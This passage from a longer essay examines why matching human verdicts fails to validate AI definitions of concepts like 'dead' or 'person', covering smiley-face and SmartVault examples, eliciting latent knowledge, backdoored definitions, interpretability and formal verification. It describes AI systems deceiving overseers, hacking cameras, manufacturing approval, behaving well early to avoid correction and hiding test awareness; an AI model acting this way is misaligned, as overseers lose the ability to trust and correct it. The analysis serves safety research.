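A sensible order is to use texts first to eliminate weak candidates, and then to ask people about the cases on which the remaining ones differ, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with AligNet. If two programs differ on one case in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 will contain only about three such cases. In the same 50 hours, people could instead judge 3,000 cases on which the programs differ and establish which program is better. But those cases are unusual by design, so the testers would still need the random sample to estimate how often the better program is wrong in ordinary use.

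## Where agreement with people stops being evidence

A definition of *dead* could match every verdict, caption and death certificate people have ever produced and still be wrong. Many rules fit the same records, and some predict whether people believe someone is dead rather than whether that person is dead. People have never ruled on some of the cases that matter. If a powerful system acts on the definition, or the definition's author wants people to accept it, somebody may benefit from the errors the testers missed.

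### Too many rules fit

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make powerful AI safe without writing a definition of happiness. Hibbard thought laws for machines would always be ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Instead, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their goal.

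Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that examples can't single out the concept the engineers have in mind. Suppose a machine is trained on pictures of three smiles, labelled yes, and of four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, labelled no. It later becomes a superintelligence and encounters a fourth smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, and smiley faces the size of molecules. One rule that fits all the training labels accepts only the fourth smile from this new set. Another also fits them all but accepts the molecular smileys too, and a superintelligence could make far more of those smileys than it could make happy people.

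The number of rules that fit is enormous. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits. A rule assigns yes or no to each picture, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, but for any unlabelled picture, half of the rules still left assign yes and half assign no. With pictures of only two pixels, for example, there are four pictures and 16 rules. After someone labels three of the pictures, two rules remain, and one assigns yes to the fourth picture while the other assigns no.

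A learner with no preference among rules would therefore need a label for every possible picture. Real learners need far fewer because they have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to choose some rules over others. That bias can favour the wrong rule, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a story that may not be true. Researchers for the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then classified 100 new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The 100 new photographs couldn't reveal this because they came from the same two sets of days.

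In a 2006 email, Hibbard told Yudkowsky not to assume "such a poor implementation" of the idea. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will have recognisers that are more accurate than people and aren't fooled by tiny smileys. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) adds that it is contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

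Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could easily tell molecular smiley faces from human smiles, but that this doesn't settle whether both count as smiles. The Mona Lisa is only paint, yet someone sorting artworks would probably say she is smiling. Hibbard excludes the molecular faces because they are useless for his purpose, but the training pictures don't show what that purpose is.

Hibbard's prediction about accuracy has held up well, since machines learned to recognise human faces long before superintelligence. But accuracy doesn't help if the target is wrong. Yudkowsky points out that a powerful machine with a perfect recogniser of human smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

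### Whether learners prefer human-like rules

If we only count the possible rules, we will underestimate how well a learner can do on new pictures. A learner that picked at random among the rules that fit would get about half of all new pictures right. Jérémie and Perrinet's animal network got 97% right, so its bias must strongly favour rules like the ones people use.

Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated such biases in 2008. *Magical Categories* ridicules the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing moves. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a network playing the board game Go without looking ahead won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program. DeepMind's best players also searched through possible moves, and games have exact rules about who has won, while there are no exact rules for what counts as *happy*. Language models may have an even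 more human bias, because they learn from what people write. One commenter on Armstrong's recent work argues that the models' values should extend to new situations about as far as human values do.

To test this, researchers need cases where two rules that fit the training data equally well give different answers. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood on snow. It then classified anything on a light background as a wolf. Armstrong and colleagues also recreated the tank story as a test, and their algorithm separated darkness from tanks. Armstrong concedes that a well-trained modern network could probably do both tasks, but only because its training data included enough wolves and tanks that the test cases are no longer new to it.

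So a good bias cuts an astronomical number of rules down to a few plausible ones, but it doesn't reliably pick the right one. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong considers an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The goal "make videos of happy people" fits the training data best, because the AI was rewarded for videos. But "make actual people happy" also fits far better than any goal involving share prices or the moons of Jupiter, so a system that understands the world should find it among the first few candidates. Armstrong hadn't proved this, but if it is true, people would only have to rule out a handful of natural mistakes.

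### Predicting the verdict instead of the fact

One natural mistake is hard to detect by asking people. Suppose an engineer embalms a man who died last week and fits the body with motors that raise the chest, a pump that pushes warm fluid through the arteries, and a speaker that answers questions. Every visitor, and every nurse who feels for a pulse, thinks the man is alive. He isn't a borderline case, since anyone who opened the body would agree that he is dead.

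Suppose one program works out from all the available evidence whether the body still functions, and another predicts what observers will conclude. On an ordinary ward they give the same answers. If three bodies like this one turn up among 3,000 test cases, the first program disagrees with the human verdicts three times and the second never does, so the testers would choose the second even though the first is right. More volunteers wouldn't help, because all of them would make the same mistake, and so would anyone who wrote about the man. A system that used the second program to keep people from dying might also use motors to make dead bodies seem alive, since that could be easier than treating patients.

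The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studied this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI runs a "SmartVault" that protects a diamond, and people watch the diamond through cameras. If a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera, the picture still shows it in place. The AI may have the information that the diamond is gone, since its internal model of the vault has to be good enough to predict what happens there. People would like to train a reporter, a program that reads this internal model and answers questions such as whether the diamond is safe.

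They can only train it on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, turns the AI's own picture of events into terms people understand. The other, the human simulator, translates only the observations correctly and then fills in the rest as a person would, according to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest for solutions. After the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

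One remedy is to add cameras, perhaps watching one another. ARC recommends many independent sensors but doesn't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat them all. ARC also thinks the situation would be dangerously unstable if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault's own AI.

ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a contest entry that used pairs of situations that look identical to the cameras, one with the diamond safe and the other with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the entry would reward reporters whose answers differ. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reporter could give different answers without giving correct ones, for example by choosing "yes" or "no" based on some irrelevant detail of the AI's internal model.

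Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general limit. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers reward correct answers about these measurements, but nobody measures sunshine, so they can't directly check what the AI reports about it. Roughly, the proof goes like this:

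1. The developers' feedback can depend only on what they observe.
2. An honest AI reports its own best guess about the sunshine. Another AI reports whatever the developers' evaluation would mark as true.
3. If every evaluation during training is correct, both get full marks.
4. A training method that looks only at behaviour has no grounds for preferring one to the other, so it can't guarantee an honest AI.

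The theorem rules out certainty, but training could still usually produce honest AIs. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that involve looking inside the system. *Dead* has the same problem as sunshine whenever the people judging a case can't see the relevant facts.

Researchers have therefore looked for the truth in models' internal activity. In a 2023 experiment that *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors when a prompt contained the name "Bob". They used probes, simple programs that read an answer from a model's internal values. Probes in the middle layers could often find the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. Other researchers trained models to keep a word secret and tested whether various methods could extract it. In both cases the researchers knew the answer and could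 check the method against it, which wouldn't be possible for a question about the concept *person* that nobody can answer.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model learns from evaluations of varying quality and is told the quality of each. Once in use, it has to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge it. No ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate, and it might extrapolate only to a very careful human who can still be fooled.

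*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging about asking a model directly what it believes. It estimates a model's belief about an event from many different responses, then checks how much of that information a single question recovers. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full estimate, while weak models did clearly worse. But the full estimate also comes from the model's responses, so a model that consistently predicted human opinion could look just as coherent as one that reported the truth.

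### Cases on which nobody has ruled

People could correct their verdict on the motorised body by opening it, but in other cases they have no verdict to correct. *Magical Categories* gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who went on breathing after severe brain damage, and whose husband and parents fought for years over whether to let her die. No model could learn from labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether ending her life support would be murder, because the moral considerations her case raised would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

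Armstrong calls this model splintering. Features that always occurred together stop doing so, just as the three definitions of mass stopped agreeing at high speeds. Concept extrapolation is deciding how to apply the old concept in the new situation. Sometimes the concept has one clear successor. For example, a car painted a new colour is still a car. Temperature has at least two successors. Physicists define it through the relation between energy and entropy, a measure of disorder, while neuroscientists study what makes a person feel hot or cold. The two can differ on a windy day, when air at the same physical temperature feels colder.

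Values can also be extended in surprising directions. Armstrong's favourite example is the American Declaration of Independence, which states that "all men are created equal". Its signers didn't intend to give women the vote, but later campaigners argued fairly directly from that statement to women's suffrage. Armstrong regards this as a successful extrapolation, though it could not have passed an agreement test in 1776.

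In 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme on value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before. Armstrong considers this harder than generalising about facts, because scientists can drop a concept that stops being useful, as biologists did with the idea of a life force. A system that is supposed to prevent suffering has to keep the concept of *suffering*, however badly it fits the system's new theory, and no experiment will show the right way to extend it.

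Armstrong thinks that current language models lack this ability, and tested one with a disguised version of Diogenes's plucked chicken. In the prompt, a scientist has defined humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 argued that the fellow was human. It recognised the similarity to the story about Plato and suggested that the listener should have used a plucked bird, but didn't consider that the fellow might be one.

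This is a single prompt, and Armstrong admits that the wording was meant to mislead, but it shows how an agreement test can fail. A definition that takes sentences as input depends on whoever chose the sentences. Many people would probably make the same mistake here, since "fellow" usually means a person. If volunteers judged the same sentences, they might well agree with Claude, and the program would pass even though the creature was a chicken.

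One commenter pointed out that Diogenes's audience saw the chicken, whereas the model received only a few words, which carry far less information than a picture. The same commenter asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions meet its moral goals. Another thought that models generalise less well than people, but that the gap is smaller than many believe. This commenter also warned that a system could become good at generalising facts and skills without generalising values, and Armstrong agreed.

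Armstrong accepted that a model trained to describe scenes could solve the chicken problem, but expected it to fail on some other unfamiliar scene, as self-driving cars still do. But driverless taxis carry passengers every day, so a system with this weakness can be useful if somebody can step in. Armstrong concedes that both sides can claim the same record confirms their view, because models keep improving and keep failing in new places.

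Armstrong argued that a good theory of generalisation would let people test, and partly prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. Testing this still requires a way to score an extension. People who agree on all everyday cases can disagree about what their values imply for a new one, so several incompatible extensions might all meet Armstrong's standard.

### Concepts too limited to guide the answer

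People might also be unable to judge the new cases usefully, even with unlimited time. Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with further versions of the humans who serve ants. In one, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the ant colonies to spear them. The ants would hate this, but they couldn't have anticipated an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

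Restricting the humans to actions that ants recognise prevents such surprises, but it also rules out effective treatments. The humans can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug, so many colonies die. In another version, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and never change it. They defend it by filling other planets with laboratories, though the ants don't know that planets exist.

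The last version resembles the definition based on what people would say if they knew all the facts. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the question would be a very different creature. If the Council decided instead to maximise the ants' pleasure, it would be relying on its own idea of what is good for them.

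Conitzer also considers reasons why humans may not be in the ants' position. AI might become faster than people, or better at particular tasks, without having ideas people could never follow. People might also keep learning through language and culture, with help from AI. Conitzer finds this last possibility fairly plausible but sees no grounds for confidence, and suggests that quantum physics may already be close to the limit of what people can understand intuitively.

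The analogy is weakest for cases that people can describe now. They may disagree about copied minds, but they understand the example well enough to argue about it, while no ant could argue about an anteater farm. The analogy is stronger for things a superintelligence might create that people can't describe. If *person* has no settled application to those things, there may be no right answer for testers to know or for a definition to match.

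### Errors that somebody is looking for

An error that testers would almost never find by chance can still matter if a powerful system looks for it. Suppose a definition of *happy* is wrong about one possible situation in a billion. A random test of 3,000 situations has about a three-in-a-million chance of including an error. A system that compares a trillion situations will encounter about a thousand errors. If any of them scores higher than every situation involving real happy people, and the system chooses the highest score, it will choose an error.

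The definition may also look fine while the system is weak. In a 2003 exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI trained to value happy faces and voices would eventually prefer "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Until the AI could replace people with mannequins, it would seem to work, because it could only produce smiles by pleasing people. Human approval during that period would be weak evidence about how the AI would behave later.

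A commenter on *Magical Categories* noticed that if such a system counted every smile equally, the few it got from its programmers early on would hardly matter compared with the number it could manufacture later. Its main reason to behave well at first would be to stop the programmers from correcting it. This argument assumes that the system plans far ahead and already has a fixed goal. If so, we should expect it to behave well during testing even if its definition is bad.

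Whoever writes a definition can have a similar incentive. A dishonest writer could add a line that returns "alive" whenever a description contains a particular ten-letter sequence. There are about 141 trillion such sequences, so a random test would practically never contain the right one, although someone reading the code might notice the line.

Even an honest author can end up with hidden errors. Suppose a first draft contains 100 errors, and people would recognise 90 of them if they saw them. The author revises the draft until nobody can find anything wrong with it. The ten remaining errors are all ones people can't recognise, so a perfect score on further tests gives no information about them.

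### Searching for disagreements

Testers could respond by having a second system search for situations in which the definition gives a different verdict than well-informed people would. They could reward that system for every error that people confirm.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes how unlabelled data can help with this. In one simple task, each picture shows either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1, and a program has to learn to tell the two kinds apart. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a program could rely on any curve of either digit, so hundreds of rules would work. Many unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1 would be good evidence that the upper and lower digits can vary separately. The program can then propose two candidate rules, one for each digit, and people can choose the one they meant.

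The same approach would work for *happy* if a system found people who smile while they are miserable. Armstrong and colleagues built a similar test, in which smiling faces at first always carry the word "happy" and other faces the word "sad". When the words and faces stop matching, the AI has to generate several candidates for what its reward was about. People still have to choose among them, because the original pictures don't show whether the face or the word was meant to matter.

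Armstrong also suggests that if a candidate goal suddenly becomes very easy to achieve, it is probably a poor substitute for the real one. Saving lives is hard, for example, so a program that saves a life with a few motors deserves suspicion.

A search that finds no errors shows only that this searcher, with this much computing power, found none, and a more capable system may later search further. One commenter expects any trained network with large inputs to get some of them badly wrong, even if it learned from plenty of data. And the search can confirm an error only if people recognise it, so it can remove the 90 visible errors in the example above and leave the other ten.

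### New rulings on hard cases

People could keep ruling on hard cases as they arise, as courts do. In the 2006 email, Hibbard pointed to a 2004 design that works this way. The machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognises.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then manufacture the agreement. It might fill space with things it classifies as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

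In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later acknowledged a different mistake in the original plan: the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard considered the argument about smiley faces moot after that. Both sides of that argument now described a machine that tampers with the source of its approval.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes having people from an earlier time judge later outcomes. If people as they are in 2026 judge what happens in 2050, a machine gains nothing by making the people of 2050 easy to please. But the judges from 2026 can't see 2050, so the machine has to predict their verdicts, and they may have no settled opinion about things that didn't exist in their time. Keeping the same judges would also preserve their mistakes, so a rule like this written in 1776 might never have given women the vote.

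Better instruments can make new rulings more reliable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Similarly, an autopsy would let people see the hidden fact about the motorised body. But no instrument would help with a copied mind if people already knew all the facts and still disagreed about what to call it.

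### Abstaining

A definition could also return "unknown" when a case is too unfamiliar, and leave the decision to people. Armstrong makes this the first stage of the 2026 programme, and thinks it would be useful even if the later stages failed. In the second stage, the system would work out which human values bear on the new case, so that it could ask people a question they can answer well.

Every case is new in some way, so a program that abstained on every new case would be useless. For example, a patient may have a combination of age, illness and hair colour that no earlier patient had. The program needs to abstain only when the novelty matters to whether the patient is dead, and judging that already takes some understanding of *dead*. Abstaining too often also creates work for people. If they use the program a billion times and it abstains once in 1,000 uses, they have to make a million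 rulings. At ten minutes each, that would keep about 80 people busy for a year.

Abstaining also works only if the case looks unfamiliar. The motorised body has a pulse, breathes and talks, so it would look normal to a program that receives only what a nurse could observe. A capable system that wanted to avoid human scrutiny would have a reason to prefer outcomes that look normal in this way. In some cases there is also no neutral option. If the program abstains on whether a patient is dead, the ventilator keeps running until somebody decides.

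## Reading the definition and proving things about it

People can read an explicit specification, and a computer can prove that it behaves in a certain way on every possible input. Neither is currently possible with a learned concept. Reading works well for short programs. Anyone who follows the arithmetic in GPT-4's reward function for the robot hand can see that the penalty for spinning too fast shrinks when it should grow. But a definition of *person* that draws on much of what people know would be far harder to read.

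### Reading 100 million lines

The rough estimate for all of a young adult's concepts was 100 million lines of code. If a careful reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour, which is probably optimistic for difficult code, one reading would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. A thousand reviewers could finish in about three months. This much work is an eighth of the labour that has gone into Cyc, so a government could afford it.

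But each reviewer would know only a thousandth of the program, and some errors don't show up in any single part. A reviewer would have approved Cyc's rule about melted bronze, for example, because the error appeared only when Cyc applied the rule to statues.

Programmers usually divide a long program into modules, which each do one job. If the module for *dead* had the average length of about 2,600 lines, a reviewer could read it in about a day and a half. But it would rely on the definitions of words such as *heart* and *irreversible*, which would rely on others. If every definition used five that the reviewer hadn't seen before, the reviewer would have 781 to read after four steps, which is about five years of work. The reviewer could stop much sooner if each module came with a short summary, such as "returns yes if the heart is beating", but somebody would still have to check that the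 summaries match the code.

Reviewers could also read a random 1% of the lines, which would take two and a half years of labour. They would probably detect a careless author, but they would miss a single bad line 99 times out of 100.

AI systems can do much of the reading. If they flagged one line in 1,000 as suspicious, one person could read all the flagged lines in three months. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a test of four ways to use language models to find logic bugs, in which the simplest methods worked best. A logic bug makes software break an unwritten rule about how it should work, often without a crash or any other failure that automated tools detect. Most errors in a definition would be logic bugs, since a program that classifies a sleeping patient as dead can run without crashing.

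To find such an error, a reviewer must already know what the program should do. An AI reviewer would rely on its own learned concept of *dead*, so it would tend to miss mistakes that it shares with the author. It might also flag correct lines because its own concept is wrong. A line of code can also look harmless and still do harm.

### Reading a network's weights

Researchers could instead leave the concept in a network's weights and try to understand the network. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards a full explanation of how its models work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal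 activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such translations for monitoring, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The amount of work reverse-engineering takes helps explain the change. In 2025, researchers tracing a language model's calculations needed a few hours to understand what it did with a prompt of only tens of words, and they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

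Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a translation into text can work:

1. One language model receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a description in English.
2. Another language model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
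3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, much like the synonyms that worked on Gemma but would mislead a person. But the descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped reveal cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

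People could learn from a translation of this kind that a model is treating a particular patient as dead, but not how it will treat the next patient. A readable program contains the rule for every patient.

Some researchers are more optimistic about networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Interpretability researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, such as one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this confusion to flaws in the design of early networks and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to one image network, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

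Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of knowing how billions of them produce a verdict. But the hypothesis, if right, would make Skalse's comparison between strong interpretability and readable programs more hopeful, because researchers might be able to extract a readable definition from a network that already applies the concept well.

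### Why people trust 17 million lines about prime numbers

In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge made the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians accepted it within a day, though one person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 42 years to read it.

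The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four grounds for this confidence:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
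4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that third parties had written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker got through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Checkers could also contain bugs, and powerful AI models found several in 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner therefore built a checker that comes with a proof that, if standard set theory is sound, the checker can't accept a false proof.

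So people had to read very little. In words, Mathlib's statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The function ζ needs a definition too, but mathematicians have an exact one.

Alpöge also proved the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, using statements that weren't already in Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each condition is for in all the statements, which take up about twenty lines. Two of the statements apply only where the real part of s is strictly greater than 0. With "at least" instead of "greater than", they would be false, because they would also cover points where the function is zero but the real part isn't 1/2. A reader can work this out in an afternoon, but no machine can confirm that the twenty lines mean what mathematicians have in mind.

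No comparable statement exists for *person*, because one that covered every case would itself be the definition and would make the other 100 million lines unnecessary.

### Checking that a formal statement says what people mean

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example of a theorem stated incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. Someone could write this in two lines of Lean using natural numbers for a, b and c. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement would be false.

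This mistake is fairly harmless because Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A mistake that leaves the statement true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a trivial proof. A careless reader might then think the proof confirmed Fermat's theorem.

Longer statements are harder to check. Mathematicians have a theorem that lists all finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, and the company Axiom recently proved it in Lean. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's proof succeeded,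 since a wrong one would probably have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false.

In that case, a reader can skip 98% of the code because a checker has verified the proofs. But they would have to read almost all of a program that defines *person*, because nearly every line affects what the word means.

A definition of *person* could still get some support from the facts that follow from it. A computer could check how well the things the definition includes fit Cyc's rules about people. But the rules have exceptions, so a mismatch wouldn't refute the definition. A good match wouldn't prove much either, because a definition that included chimpanzees would pass many of the same checks. Chimpanzees also have heads, sleep at night and look after their young.

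AI has made proofs so easy to produce that stating the right thing to prove is becoming the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point about software in *The proof is in the spec*. They think combining AI with formal methods is excellent for finding bugs, partly because writing a formal model forces people to think about their assumptions. But a proof covers only the model and specification that people chose.

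Those specifications are often wrong even for simple tasks. In 2026, researchers used AI agents to audit 161 programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification meant to match it. The audit found that the specifications for 80 problems were arguably wrong, and that the English descriptions of another 13 allowed valid readings that differed from the official one. The problems' creators reviewed and accepted each verdict. Sometimes the formal code covers a different claim altogether. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

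The audit is mildly encouraging because AI agents found so many errors. But the agents could compare each specification with a few sentences of English that people mostly understood in the same way, whereas people disagree about what *person* means.

### What a computer can prove about a definition

Outside mathematics, proof works best when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted the tests into formal specifications,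 and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. Testing could not have shown this, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on CompCert, a compiler that people proved correct in the 2000s, at 42,000 lines and three person-years. At that pace, 180 million lines would take about 13,000 person-years. Human experts might have found shorter proofs, but the difference is still enormous.

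A program for *dead* would allow similar proofs of some properties:

- It always returns an answer.
- It never counts the same patient as both dead and alive at the same moment.
- Its answer doesn't depend on the patient's name, or on the order in which the description lists the facts.
- Nobody with normal circulation counts as dead.

Suppose a simple program takes two numbers between 0 and 1: c for how far circulation has failed, and b for how far brain function has failed. It calculates 0.6c + 0.4b and returns "dead" if the result is above 0.5. For anyone with normal circulation, c is 0, so the result is 0.4b. Since b is at most 1, the result can't exceed 0.4. This proves that the program never returns "dead" for such a patient, whichever of the infinitely many possible values b has.

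The same algebra applies to a patient on a ventilator whose brain has irreversibly stopped working, so the program would call this patient alive. The proof is valid, but the property people asked for is wrong under California law, which counts the patient as dead. A prover can help people discover such mistakes if the program correctly classifies a case that their property gets wrong. For example, people might reasonably require the program to classify anyone who has a pulse and answers questions as alive. A program that correctly classified the embalmed man with motors and a speaker as dead would violate this requirement, so the proof would fail, and the computer might return his case as a counterexample.

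Many useful properties involve other fuzzy concepts. Proving "Nobody who is asleep is dead" requires a definition of *asleep*. That definition is easy to write if the input is a hospital chart with a box for sleep, but a program that takes physical states as input needs another long definition. A bad definition could make the proof worthless. If the program for *asleep* always returned "no", the computer could prove that nobody who is asleep is dead, but it could also prove that everybody who is asleep is dead. People would also have to test the definition of *asleep* on real sleepers.

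A computer can also compare two independently written definitions. It may prove that they agree on every input, or find an input where they disagree, which people can then judge. If the definitions are large programs, it may do neither.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using proofs to keep powerful AI systems safe. Their approach uses a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then has to show that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right, either with certainty or with a limit on the probability of failure.

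They argue that testing alone isn't enough, and compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison works well for the world model, which corresponds to the engineers' theory, but less well for the specification, because people rarely disagree about whether a bridge has collapsed.

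Dalrymple and colleagues' main example of a specification is that an AI should never do anything that may plausibly cause harm to a human. This needs definitions of *harm* and *cause*, and they acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general. It also needs a definition of *human* that covers the cases of embryos and brain-dead patients. They mention existing theories of harm and causation, and suggest defining harm separately for each setting. Because any single specification may be inadequate, they also suggest using several at once.

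Critics doubt that this will work for the risks people worry about most. One points out that engineers used formal methods on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could guarantee that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. The same critic asks how anyone could define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. Another critic, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, finds it absurd to claim that people will be able to specify and verify any nontrivial safety property. This critic also complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood settings when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when arguing that it is necessary.

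One of the proposal's co-authors replied to these objections in 2025 that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value, because it can mark some situations as off limits in a particular setting, such as an electrical grid. AI tools could search for gaps in a specification by working out its surprising consequences. People with different views can also inspect an explicit specification, while it is much less clear how a written constitution affects a language model's behaviour.

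The reply also concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. The approach also isn't meant for systems clever enough to discover and exploit new laws of physics. Both sides therefore seem to accept that nobody can currently give a general specification of a concept like *harm*, but they disagree about how much people can achieve with narrower substitutes. If a superintelligence could write the general definition, the critics' objection to the specification would be much weaker, but people would first need a reason to believe that the definition was right.

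### Definitions that err on one side

One kind of substitute is a definition that makes mistakes in only one direction. In the reply, the co-author gives the example of a new virus. Predicting exactly how it would affect a person might require simulating the whole body. It is easier to check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the co-author argues, the virus can't infect people. A rule that blocks every virus that might enter a cell therefore doesn't need a definition of *harm*.

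The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Even a rule that seldom makes a mistake can block many harmless orders for DNA. Suppose that 100 out of a million orders are dangerous, and that a cautious rule blocks all of these and 1% of the others. It would block about 10,000 harmless orders, or 100 for every dangerous one. The rule also depends on a claim about biology, because a proof that a virus can't enter cells wouldn't rule out that somebody could use the same DNA to cause harm in another way.

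For *dead*, the cautious direction depends on the purpose. Before a burial, people want to be sure that nobody alive counts as dead, so a rule could require that the heart has been stopped for a whole day. The same rule would end most organ donation, because organs don't last that long without blood. It might also keep a dead patient on a ventilator that someone else needs.

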